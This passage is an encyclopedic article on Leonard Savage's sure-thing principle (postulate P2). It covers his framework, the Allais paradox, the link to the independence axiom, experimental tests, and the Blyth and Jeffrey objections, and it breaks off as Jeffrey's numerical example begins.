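# Savage's sure-thing principle: postulate P2 in The Foundations of Statistics and what it requires

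## Savage's framework and postulate P2, 1950 to 1954

The sure-thing principle is a rule of decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose without knowing how things will turn out. Roughly, someone who would choose the same option whether or not a certain event happened should choose it without waiting to find out. The American statistician Leonard Savage named the principle and used it to motivate several of the postulates in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In that book he set out to derive, from a person's preferences among courses of action, both how probable the person takes each event to be and how much each outcome is worth to them. Most later writers who speak of the sure-thing principle mean P2, the second of his seven postulates, which is also the one they have disputed most.

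### States, consequences and acts

Savage defined the world as whatever the person is uncertain about, and a state as a description of the world that leaves nothing relevant to the decision undetermined. Exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states, and it obtains if the true state is in it. If the world is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event containing twelve of them. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, including effects on money, health or the well-being of others. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

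Savage's example is an omelet. A man's wife has just broken five good eggs into a bowl when he comes in and volunteers to finish making it. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl and will go to waste if he does not use it. He has three acts to choose from, and there are two possible states.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
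| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act in Savage's sense, which assigns one consequence to each state. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act.

Savage answered the obvious objections that the table is too simple by enlarging it. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet of six, the table has four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If a spoiled omelet would force a new decision about breakfast, several more specific acts replace "break it into the bowl", such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is spoiled. An act is therefore a whole plan, which the person picks once, and time plays no formal part in the theory.

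Taken to its limit, this method would require everyone to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, considering every possible history of the universe. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not manage it even for a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, people have to confine their attention to a small world, a deliberately simplified problem with few states and few acts. A small world ignores some distinctions between states but does not discard any states. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state in a world that consists of that egg, but an event with 2,048 states in the world of the whole dozen. Savage admitted that he had no criteria for choosing a good small world and left the choice to judgment and experience. This is a real gap, because the postulates apply only after somebody has drawn up the table.

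### Preference as an ordering

The only other element of the framework is a preference relation between acts, where f ≽ g means that the person does not prefer g to f, and so regards f as at least as good as g. Savage's first postulate, P1, is that this relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two acts f and g, f ≽ g or g ≽ f. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

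Savage wanted choices to reveal preferences, at least in principle, without relying on introspection. A person who prefers f to g would choose f if these were the only acts available. A single choice does not distinguish preference from indifference, so he suggested adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts. An indifferent person will choose whichever act carries the bonus. Savage conceded that the tester must already know what counts as a bonus. Completeness rules out being unable to compare two acts. He considered giving it up, but guessed that the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism.

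Savage thought P1 and the later postulates were crude but serviceable as predictions of what people do. His main use for them was "to police my own decisions for consistency". He compared them with the rules of logic, which describe actual thinking poorly but help people find contradictions among their beliefs. He had no refutation for someone who said they would rather follow their tastes than his theory, and could only report his own experience. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and on reflection he changed at least one of the three preferences.

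### The letter to Samuelson and the paper with Friedman

Savage had been using a version of the principle for some years before the book came out. In 1950 he was corresponding with Paul Samuelson, an MIT economist who was then a severe critic of expected utility theory. Under that theory, a person should rank gambles by the average utility of their prizes, weighted by probability. According to Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, the letters led Samuelson to accept the theory and Savage to revise his reasons for it. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a web note based on Moscati's article, identifies one sentence of Savage's as decisive. Savage wrote that if the consequence of action I is not preferable to that of action II in any possible event, and the consequence of II is preferable in some possible event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II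 to I".

*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) gives a more complicated history. In its account, Savage first won Samuelson over with an argument about book-making, or betting. Samuelson then found a reason he thought better, which was that the possible outcomes of a gamble are mutually exclusive. Samuelson in turn convinced Savage that expected utility needs the full strength of the independence axiom, a condition on mixtures of lotteries. Savage had supposed that something weaker would be enough.

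In May 1952 Savage presented the principle as an axiom at a colloquium on risk in Paris. The same year, he and the economist Milton Friedman published a paper that used it to support an empirical claim. They argued that the postulates behind expected utility are "introspectively very appealing", that a reader would not deliberately violate them, and that this gives some reason to expect people to behave accordingly. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, objects that people may sincerely endorse a principle and still break it, and that Friedman and Savage did not explain why endorsing a principle would lead people to follow it. This is a good objection to the 1952 paper, but it has little force against Savage's 1954 book, which mainly recommends the postulates as a way to police decisions. A principle that people endorse but sometimes break is well suited to that purpose, because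 they can use it to correct their choices.

### The businessman and the informal principle

The section of the book that introduces the principle opens with a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property. He considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant to how attractive the purchase is. So he asks whether he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and finds that he would. He then asks the same about the Democrat, and again finds that he would buy. He concludes that he should buy, although he does not know who will win. Cambridge University Press has also put this section online as a separate chapter, Savage (2012), *The sure-thing principle*.

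Savage then gave the reasoning a more general form, for any acts f and g and any event B:

- If the person would not prefer f to g knowing that B obtains, and would not prefer f to g knowing that B does not obtain, then the person does not prefer f to g.
- If the person would definitely prefer g to f knowing that B obtains, would not prefer f to g knowing that B does not obtain, and does not regard B as virtually impossible, then the person definitely prefers g to f.

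The proviso about impossibility is needed because an advantage that arises only in an event one has ruled out is no reason to choose anything. Savage remarked that the principle all too seldom settles a decision but that, except possibly for P1, he knew of no other principle outside logic that people accept so readily.

Savage nevertheless declined to make the sure-thing principle a postulate. P1 mentions only acts and preferences. The informal principle also mentions what the person would prefer "knowing that" something obtains, and what they regard as virtually impossible, and the theory has not yet defined either. To use the principle in a proof, Savage would have needed further postulates about knowledge and possibility. He instead treated it as a loose idea that could suggest exact postulates in the terms he already had.

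### P2 and preference given an event

Savage needed to define "the person would prefer f to g if they knew that B obtained" using only preferences among acts. He reasoned that, if B obtains, it cannot matter what f and g would have yielded outside B. One can therefore alter both acts outside B so that they agree there, and ask which altered act the person prefers. The altered acts differ only within B, so the answer should show how the person ranks f and g given B.

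There are many ways to make two acts agree outside B, however, and different ways might give different answers. P2 is the assumption that they never do: if two acts agree outside an event, replacing what they share there by another shared part leaves the preference between them unchanged. In symbols, let fBh be the act that matches f on B and h outside B. Then P2 is the condition that, for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event B,

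fBh ≽ gBh if and only if fBh′ ≽ gBh′.

Fishburn and Wakker illustrate this with four acts that pay in dollars and a race among three horses. B is the event that horse 1 loses.

| Act | B: horse 2 wins | B: horse 3 wins | Not B: horse 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| g | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| f′ | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| g′ | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Outside B, f agrees with g, and f′ agrees with g′. Within B, f agrees with f′, and g agrees with g′. Under P2, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′, since the only change is that the shared payoff outside B goes from 3 to 4. Whether a person prefers f or g depends on how they rate the two horses and how they value the money, not on P2.

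If somebody preferred f to g but g′ to f′, we could not say whether they would rather have the payments 0 and 7 or the payments 1 and 5 in the event that horse 1 loses, because the answer would depend on whether the last column contained 3 dollars or 4. P2 excludes such cases, which allowed Savage to define conditional preference: f ≽ g given B if fBh ≽ gBh for some act h, which under P2 is the same as for every act h. Like the preference relation in P1, this relation is complete, because P1 ranks fBh and gBh, and transitive, because one can compare three acts using the same h for all of them. If f and g agree throughout B, the person is indifferent between them given B.

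The definition doesn't mention knowledge or time, but it serves the same purpose as "knowing that B obtains" in the informal principle. Savage showed this with a person who will find out whether B obtains before choosing between f and g. That person has four plans: f in either case, g in either case, f if B obtains and g otherwise, or g if B obtains and f otherwise. Any two plans that are the same outside B differ only on B, so the ranking of f and g given B determines the ranking of the two plans, whatever their shared part is. Hence a plan that is best among the four can prescribe f on B exactly when f ≽ g given B. What the person would do after learning that B obtains can therefore be inferred from their earlier preferences among the plans.

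An event B is null, or "virtually impossible", if the person is indifferent between every pair of acts given B, so that what happens in B makes no difference to any preference. The empty event is null, any event contained in a null event is null, and so is the union of finitely many null events. If not-B is null, the person's preferences given B are the same as their overall preferences. If the set of all states is null, the person does not care what happens to them, which is different from thinking everything impossible. A later postulate excludes this case.

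With these definitions Savage could prove a formal counterpart of the businessman's reasoning, his Theorem 2. Divide the states into finitely many events B₁, …, Bₙ that do not overlap and together cover everything. If f ≽ g given each of them, then f ≽ g; and if the preference is strict given at least one of them, it is strict overall. (Savage's own version is slightly more general, since it also covers partitions of a single event.)

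The proof changes f into g one event at a time. Let k₁ be the act that matches g on B₁ and f everywhere else. Since f and k₁ agree outside B₁, the preference for f over g given B₁ means that f ≽ k₁. Next let k₂ match g on both B₁ and B₂, and f elsewhere. On B₂, k₁ matches f and k₂ matches g. Outside B₂, both acts match g on B₁ and f elsewhere. This step needs P2, which ensures that the preference for f over g given B₂ doesn't depend on what the acts share outside B₂, so k₁ ≽ k₂. After n steps the act is g, which gives the chain f ≽ k₁ ≽ k₂ ≽ … ≽ g, and f ≽ g follows by transitivity. If any preference in the chain is strict, then f ≻ g.

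For the businessman, the chain's only intermediate act is to buy only if the Democrat wins. He prefers buying outright to this conditional purchase because the two differ only if the Republican wins, and in that event he would rather buy. He prefers the conditional purchase to not buying at all because those two differ only if the Democrat wins, and in that event he would also rather buy. P1 covers every act, so the conditional purchase must have a place in his ordering even if no seller offers it.

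Under Theorem 2, a dominance condition, an act that is at least as good as another in every case of a partition is at least as good overall. Savage derived it from P1 and P2 and did not discuss the converse. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that the converse also holds, so the dominance condition and P2 are equivalent given P1.

### The tennis racket and the bathing suit

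The preferences so far have been among acts. Savage defined preference between consequences through constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. A person prefers x to y if they prefer the constant act that yields x to the one that yields y. This raises the question of whether learning that some event obtains could reverse such a preference.

Under Savage's third postulate, P3, learning that an event has occurred does not change how a person ranks consequences: for any consequences x and y and any event B that is not null, x ≽ y given B if and only if x ≽ y. Savage discussed a seeming exception, in which a person going on a picnic with friends has enough money for either a tennis racket or a bathing suit, and prefers the bathing suit. If they learned that the picnic would not be near water, they would presumably prefer the racket. Savage answered that owning a racket and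 owning a bathing suit are acts, not consequences in his sense, because their consequences vary with the location. The consequences are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. Knowing where the picnic will be does not change how the person ranks these.

Neither P2 nor P3 implies the other. The picnic example shows how preferences can satisfy P2 but violate P3. Suppose we keep the faulty description, which treats the two possessions as consequences, and the person values the suit above the racket near water and the racket above the suit away from it. If they judge an act by adding up what it is worth to them in each location, their preferences satisfy P2, because a part that two acts share adds the same amount to both, but they violate P3. How innocuous P3 is therefore depends on whether consequences can always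 be described finely enough that their value does not vary with the state. Savage thought it clear that they could be if the analysis were carried to its limit.

Savage presented P2, P3 and P7 as offshoots of the sure-thing principle; P7 concerns acts that have infinitely many consequences. Most authors since have used the name for P2 alone, which can mislead a reader of the early documents. The sentence in the 1950 letter is about the *consequences* of two actions in each event. Baccelli and Hartmann say this case falls under P3, not P2, whereas the example in the 1952 paper with Friedman arguably does fall under P2. If they are right, the sentence that supposedly converted Samuelson was not an argument for P2, the postulate that later caused the trouble.

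### From preferences to expected utility

P1 and P2 alone do not amount to expected utility. Take a partition into at least three events, none of them null, and acts that are constant on each. Fishburn and Wakker report a theorem, which the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960, that under standard assumptions of ordering and continuity P2 is equivalent to the existence of functions V₁, …, Vₙ such that the person ranks acts by the sum

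V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ),

where fⱼ is the consequence of f in event j. Each event makes its own contribution, unaffected by what the act yields elsewhere. But the functions may differ from one event to the next in any way at all, as they do for the picnicker who values a bathing suit only near water. In expected utility they all have the form Vⱼ = P(Eⱼ) × u, a probability for the event multiplied by one utility function that serves for all events.

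The remaining postulates narrow the sum down to that form. P4 requires that the event on which a person would rather stake a prize does not depend on the prize, and P5 that the person is not indifferent among all acts. P6 is a continuity condition. It requires that, for any strict preference, one can divide the states into finitely many events so minor that changing a consequence on any one of them does not overturn the preference. P7 covers acts with infinitely many consequences.

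Savage defines probability through preferences between bets. A person regards event A as more probable than event C if they would rather win a prize in case of A than win the same prize in case of C. P2 ensures that these comparisons are consistent with the addition of probabilities. Suppose a person regards A as more probable than C, and D is an event that overlaps neither. If both bets are extended to pay the prize in D as well, they still have the same payoff as each other in D, as they did when neither paid there. P2 therefore requires the preference between them to stay the same, so the person must regard "A or D" as more probable than "C or D". The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, whom Savage named as an influence, had stated this additivity condition in 1931, and Fishburn and Wakker note that it is identical to the sure-thing principle when there are only two consequences.

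Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all the postulates, there is exactly one probability measure P over events, and a utility function u over consequences, such that

f ≽ g if and only if the average of u(f(s)) over the states s, weighted by P, is at least as great as the average of u(g(s)).

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. This is subjective expected utility, called subjective because the probabilities are the person's own. In the omelet example, suppose that having to wash a saucer lowers the cook's utility by 1 unit, and that having no omelet is 49 units worse than having a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. If p is the cook's probability that the sixth egg is rotten, breaking it straight into the bowl is at least as good as using the saucer when (1 − p) × 1 ≥ p × 49, which means p is at most 1/50.

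Anyone who chooses by such averages satisfies P2. In the horse race, the averages for f and g both contain the term P(horse 1 wins) × u(3), so it cancels in the comparison. The term containing u(4) cancels in the same way for f′ and g′.

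## P2, von Neumann–Morgenstern independence and the Allais gambles, from 1952

Before Savage, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from conditions on preference in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, for the simpler case in which the person knows the probabilities. In their theory, the person has preferences among lotteries, which are lists of prizes with given numerical probabilities. The condition on lotteries that corresponds to P2 is the independence axiom.

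### The independence axiom

Let p, q and r be lotteries and let α be a number strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery in which the person plays p with probability α and r otherwise. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives independence in this form: for all such p, q, r and α,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Suppose somebody prefers $100 for certain to a 50% chance of $250. If each option is mixed with a lottery that pays nothing, with α = 0.2, independence requires the person to prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $250. The example also depends on what Mongin calls the principle of compound lotteries, by which a 20% chance of playing a lottery with a 50% chance of winning counts as a 10% chance of winning.

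The usual argument for the axiom is that the person never receives both parts of a mixture. Left shoes are worth more to someone who has the matching right shoes, but a prize from p can't complement a prize from r in this way, because only one of the two lotteries takes place. Savage used the same point against a supposed counterexample. A person might prefer a year of army rations to a year of caviar, but prefer a 10% chance of caviar at each meal to rations at every meal. Savage replied that a person who draws a lot at each meal will almost certainly eat a mixture of rations and caviar over the year. That is a different prize from a steady diet of either, so the example doesn't conflict with the axiom.

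Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker explain that they mixed whole classes of lotteries among which the person is indifferent. Mixing two classes makes sense only if the result does not depend on which lottery one picks from each class, which is a form of independence. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud published an explanation of where von Neumann and Morgenstern had implicitly assumed it.

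### What P2 leaves out

P2 also lets a person ignore a shared part, but that part is what two acts yield outside an event B, and P2 uses no number α. The more important difference is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats winning $10 if a fair coin lands heads and winning $10 if it lands tails as the same option, a 50% chance of $10, while Savage's treats them as two acts. P2 alone does not require anyone to be indifferent between them.

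A person might count each dollar received on heads as two points and each dollar received on tails as one, and rank acts by total points. These preferences satisfy P2, because any payment two acts share on one side of the coin adds the same number of points to both. But the person prefers $10 on heads to $10 on tails, even while agreeing that the coin is fair. Both acts are then the same lottery, a half chance of $10, so the person has no consistent ranking of lotteries to which independence could apply.

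Known probabilities alone do not make P2 and independence equivalent, as the coin example shows, although Pawitan and Lee (2021) treat them as sufficient in *On rereading Savage*. Fishburn and Wakker prove the equivalence by also assuming that a person is indifferent between acts that yield the same lottery, along with standard ordering and continuity conditions. They divide the states into n equally probable events and start from the sum V₁(f₁) + … + Vₙ(fₙ) that P2 makes available. Swapping the consequences of two events leaves the lottery unchanged, so the person must be indifferent to the swap. The functions V₁ to Vₙ can therefore differ only by constants, and one utility function works for all the events, which gives expected utility and therefore independence.

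In Savage's complete theory, this further assumption is a theorem. If two acts yield the same consequences with the same probabilities, one can turn the first into the second by exchanging consequences between equally probable events, and the other postulates ensure that each exchange leaves the person indifferent. Savage then proved independence too. He remarked that his seven postulates are quite different from those of von Neumann and Morgenstern but imply them. He meant this to answer people who found the earlier postulates arbitrary, and he reported that at least one serious critic had changed his mind on seeing how much followed from the sure-thing principle.

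### Adding an event to both bets

Independence takes numerical probabilities as given, but P2 can be applied without them. Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with bets on a race among three horses.

| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| on A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| on B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| on A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| on B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Both bets in the lower pair also pay $100 if C wins, so under P2 anyone who would rather bet on A than on B must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C". Savage compared the extra $100 to a consolation prize, which should not affect the person's guess.

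If the person has numerical probabilities, this amounts to adding P(C) to both sides of P(A) > P(B), but P2 gives the result before any numbers exist. The step can also be applied twice. If four events do not overlap, and A seems more probable than B and C more probable than D, then "A or C" is more probable than "B or C", which is more probable than "B or D".

Comparisons of this kind do not by themselves guarantee numerical probabilities. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found orderings of finitely many events that satisfy the condition but do not match any assignment of probabilities. Savage obtained numerical probabilities by adding P6, which provides events improbable enough to be used to measure the probabilities of others.

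### Paris, 1952

The French economist Maurice Allais, the principle's most determined opponent, was in Savage's audience at the Paris colloquium of 1952. Mongin's detailed study of the proceedings describes a clash between an American school led by Samuelson and Savage and a French school led by Allais. According to Mongin, Allais's example was originally about "the rational man", as distinct from "the real man". Allais claimed that a very prudent person could reasonably choose in a way that expected utility theory forbids. From the late 1970s, most decision theorists instead used the example as evidence that people do not in fact maximise expected utility.

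Allais put problems of this kind to Savage, whose answers violated his own principle. Savage discussed the example in *The Foundations of Statistics*, as the last in a list of objections to utility theory. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, and Savage replaced them with dollar prizes. The example has two situations, and in each the person chooses between two gambles.

| | Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Status quo |
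|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Gamble 1 | – | 1 | – |
| | Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3 | – | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| | Gamble 4 | 0.10 | – | 0.90 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they would not take even a small risk of ending up with nothing for a chance at the larger fortune. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

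No utility function fits both preferences. Write U(0) for the utility of the status quo. A person who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.89 U($500,000) + 0.01 U(0).

Subtracting 0.89 U($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U(0).

The preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 requires

0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U($500,000) + 0.89 U(0),

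and subtracting 0.89 U(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U($500,000),

which is the previous inequality reversed. The contradiction does not depend on how much the person values money or dislikes risk.

### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage admitted that he had immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and that he still felt "an intuitive attraction to those preferences". But he had since come to see the problem differently by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which would decide the prize in whichever gamble he chose. The prizes are in units of $100,000.

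| | Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Gamble 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Gamble 2 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| | Gamble 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

If the draw produces any ticket from 12 to 100, the choice makes no difference in either situation. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. In both situations he had to decide whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He thought everyone should accept that the two choices depend on this one question, but that the answer was a matter of taste. He preferred the gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and reversed his other preference, now favoring Gamble 3 over Gamble 4. Someone who preferred the chance could also satisfy P2 by choosing Gambles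 2 and 4.

Savage believed that he had corrected an error by changing his mind. He conceded that preferences, being subjective, cannot be mistaken in one sense, but gave an example of another sense in which they can. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and feels tempted to order it with a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for the car if he already owned it, and he realises that he has made an error.

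The analogy shows how a large shared amount can distort a comparison, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Allais. The man gets the same radio for the same money whether or not he buys the car that day. A defender of the Allais preferences can agree about the radio and still hold that the shared $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100 matters, because it makes Gamble 1 a certainty. Anyone who chooses Gamble 2 and wins nothing has given up a certain $500,000, whereas 89 of the 90 tickets that win nothing under Gamble 4 also win nothing under Gamble 3.

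One could try to reconcile these feelings with P2 by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a different consequence from plain "nothing". The rows of the table would then no longer match on ticket 1, and P2 would not apply. Savage discussed this kind of redescription through the example of a pilot who risks his life on a stunt, seemingly for nothing, but may be trying to prove his courage. He thought such reinterpretations were sometimes quite acceptable and sometimes so strained that they made the theory true by definition, and he knew of no firm rule for telling which.

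Savage wrote that anyone who maintains the Allais preferences after thorough deliberation "must abandon, or modify, the principle", because such a conflict is intolerable in a normative theory. He did not claim to have refuted Allais. He thought that each person has to decide by reflection whether to trust the theory or their first impression of the case, and that deduction would typically be of little help.

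### Why the tickets matter

As Allais stated them, the four gambles are lotteries. They come without states, and P2 has nothing to apply to until somebody supplies a table like Savage's. Independence applies directly, as Mongin shows. Let l be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Every gamble is then a mixture in the proportions 0.11 and 0.89:

- Gamble 1 mixes $500,000 with $500,000.
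- Gamble 2 mixes l with $500,000.
- Gamble 3 mixes $500,000 with nothing.
- Gamble 4 mixes l with nothing.

Independence requires both choices to follow the person's ranking of $500,000 against l. Allais nevertheless aimed his example at Savage's principle. Mongin considers this the wrong target and the mistake a common one at the time.

The difference matters because the tickets can be assigned in other ways. For example, Gamble 4 could pay its $2,500,000 on tickets 12 to 21.

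| Gamble | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–21 | Tickets 22–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble 4, moved | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The probabilities are the same as before, but the two gambles no longer agree on all the tickets from 12 to 100. A person can now prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and the moved Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, without violating P2. To recover the conflict, we must also assume that the person is indifferent between the moved Gamble 4 and the original, since they offer equal chances of equal prizes. Then, by transitivity, a person who prefers the moved Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must also prefer the original Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

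In *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987), Peter Fishburn suggested refocusing the debate between Allais and Savage on these two assumptions, transitivity and what he called the reduction principle. Under the reduction principle, preference between uncertain acts depends only on their probability distributions over outcomes. Someone with the Allais preferences can therefore keep P2 by giving up either transitivity or reduction. A person who expects to feel regret has a reason to give up reduction. In the original assignment of prizes to tickets, ticket 1 loses under Gamble 4 but would have won under Gamble 3, and moving the prize to a different ticket changes which losses the person could have avoided.

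The arrangement does affect people's choices. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, cite an experiment by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) in which the Allais pattern became much rarer when the prizes were laid out state by state. However, neither Allais nor Savage could easily have used this effect to resolve their dispute. Savage's postulates imply the reduction principle, and Mongin finds that Allais accepted it, if only in passing, when he supposed that his prudent choosers understood the probability calculus. Since they shared this principle, they really did disagree about whether a shared part can matter.

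### Do people accept the principle on reflection?

Savage had reported only his own reflection, and he had invented the theory. He left the verdict to each person's reflection, so experiments can test his expectation that reflection would favour the principle. It is harder to conclude from them whether the principle is right, because a subject may change an answer to please the experimenter, or stick to it without having understood the argument. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has argued that philosophical debate alone should settle norms, because a norm based on evidence about behaviour can't serve as a standard for judging that behaviour. On Savage's view the evidence counts for more, but only if the subjects have actually reflected.

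In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make two Allais choices. Those who had violated the principle then read an argument for it, those who had conformed read an argument for violating it, and everyone chose again. Violation remained the most common pattern, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

Almost half a century later, economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test online with 147 people, who knew that one of their choices would determine a real payment. At first, 87 people conformed to the principle and 60 violated it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the violators switched to conforming and 33 of the conformers switched to violating, so the totals barely changed, to 86 and 61. The violations were initially split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite,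 but in the second round 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the opposite.

The experimenters concluded that Allais was right and that violating the principle can be reasonable. Their figures are strong evidence against the idea that explaining the principle is enough to persuade people to accept it, but weaker evidence that Allais had the better argument. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of those who read it, while 36% of those who read Allais's adopted his pattern. Allais's pattern became more common partly because more people had started out conforming to the principle and so read his argument. The opposite pattern became less common partly because nobody had argued for it.

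Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result closer to what Savage expected by asking subjects about the principle first. In their experiment, 83% of subjects wanted their choices to obey it, but three quarters of these then made choices that violated it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had been inconsistent changed their choices and 16% dropped the principle. Their subjects had endorsed a general rule without seeing what it would require in a particular case, whereas the Osnabrück subjects had seen this, so the principle may be more attractive in the abstract.

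Esponda and Vespa divided P2 into two requirements. First, a person who prefers f to g when thinking only about the event in which the choice matters should also prefer f to g in the whole problem. Second, the preference within that event should not depend on what the two acts share outside it. In their version of the Allais problem, the prizes are $100 million and $500 million, and an urn contains 1 red ball, 10 yellow and 89 blue. Some subjects saw the gambles in the ordinary way. The others learned what they would receive if the ball was blue, then chose what they wanted if it was red or yellow. They chose before the draw, so they had the same options as the first group, but Esponda and Vespa used the wording to lead them through Savage's reasoning without trying to persuade them.

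This change in wording roughly halved the violations in four other problems. In an urn problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, for example, they fell from 57.7% to 27.8%. In the Allais problem, the share who took the safer option in the second situation, the equivalent of Gamble 3, rose from 28.6% to 50.8%, the same direction in which Savage had changed his own choice. Yet violations of P2 rose from 19.1% to 28.6%, though the difference could be due to chance. When 131 other people answered both versions, violations fell from 35.1% to 25.9%, which could also be due to chance. In that group, 57% of those who had violated P2 in the ordinary version conformed in the second, while only 16% of those who had conformed went the other way. This gap does little to support Savage, because it would have been even wider, at 74% against 26%, if people's second answers had been unrelated to their first.

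Esponda and Vespa also ran the Allais problem using real prizes of $10 and $20 and about 60 people for each version. When people considered only the balls that mattered, which was Savage's way of looking at the problem, Allais's own pattern fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. But the opposite pattern, which also violates P2, rose from 10.3% to 31.7%, so people were no more consistent with P2 overall.

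## When the choice affects the event: Blyth, Jeffrey and Pearl, from 1972

The Allais gambles challenge P2 itself. In 1972 the mathematician Colin Blyth objected instead to the informal principle that Savage had used to motivate P2. Savage's businessman, who would buy the property whichever candidate won, assumed that his purchase would not affect the election. If it could, buying might be the better choice whoever won and still be a mistake, because it might make the candidate who was worse for him more likely to win.

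Pawitan and Lee point out that the businessman compares only two acts, whereas P2 involves four, so his reasoning illustrates dominance better than P2. Given P1, dominance and P2 are equivalent, but only for acts that are functions from states to consequences. Whether the objection applies to P2 therefore depends on whether the cases the businessman considers are events in Savage's sense.

### Blyth's game

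Blyth's game relies on Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within each of two groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a box contains 200 cards. Each card is red or blue and large or small, and some are winning cards.

| | Large cards that win | Small cards that win | All cards that win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 73 of 100 |
| Blue | 9 of 10 (90%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 27 of 100 |

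The player names a color, draws at random until a card of that color appears, and gets a dollar if it is a winning card. A player who knew the final card would be large would name blue, and so would a player who knew it would be small. But a player who does not know the card's size should name red, which wins 73% of the time, compared with 27% for blue.

Blyth concluded that the sure-thing principle is "not applicable" to alternatives that involve sequential operations. However, the repeated drawing is not essential, since the percentages would be the same if the red and blue cards were in separate boxes and the player drew once from one of them. The reversal occurs because naming red gives the player a 90% chance of getting a large card, and naming blue gives only a 10% chance.

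In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2016) reports a conversation in which Blyth recalled that Savage was at first concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks that it is one. He does not give Savage's reasons, but there is a good one in Savage's framework. A state must settle everything relevant, including which red card the player would draw after naming red and which blue card after naming blue. In 81% of cases, the red card would be large and the blue one small, and in those cases red has the better chance, 80% against 20%. The states in which the final card is large depend on the color the player names, so "the final card is large" is not a single set of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* likewise holds that data of this kind only appear to be counterexamples to the principle.

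### The election for mayor

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simpler example in 1982, in a paper also called *The Sure Thing Principle*. He made the election a mayoral one and supposed that the businessman believes, perhaps with excellent reason, that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. In Pearl's retelling, the businessman also expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys it.

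Jeffrey used no numbers, but the following ones fit his story.

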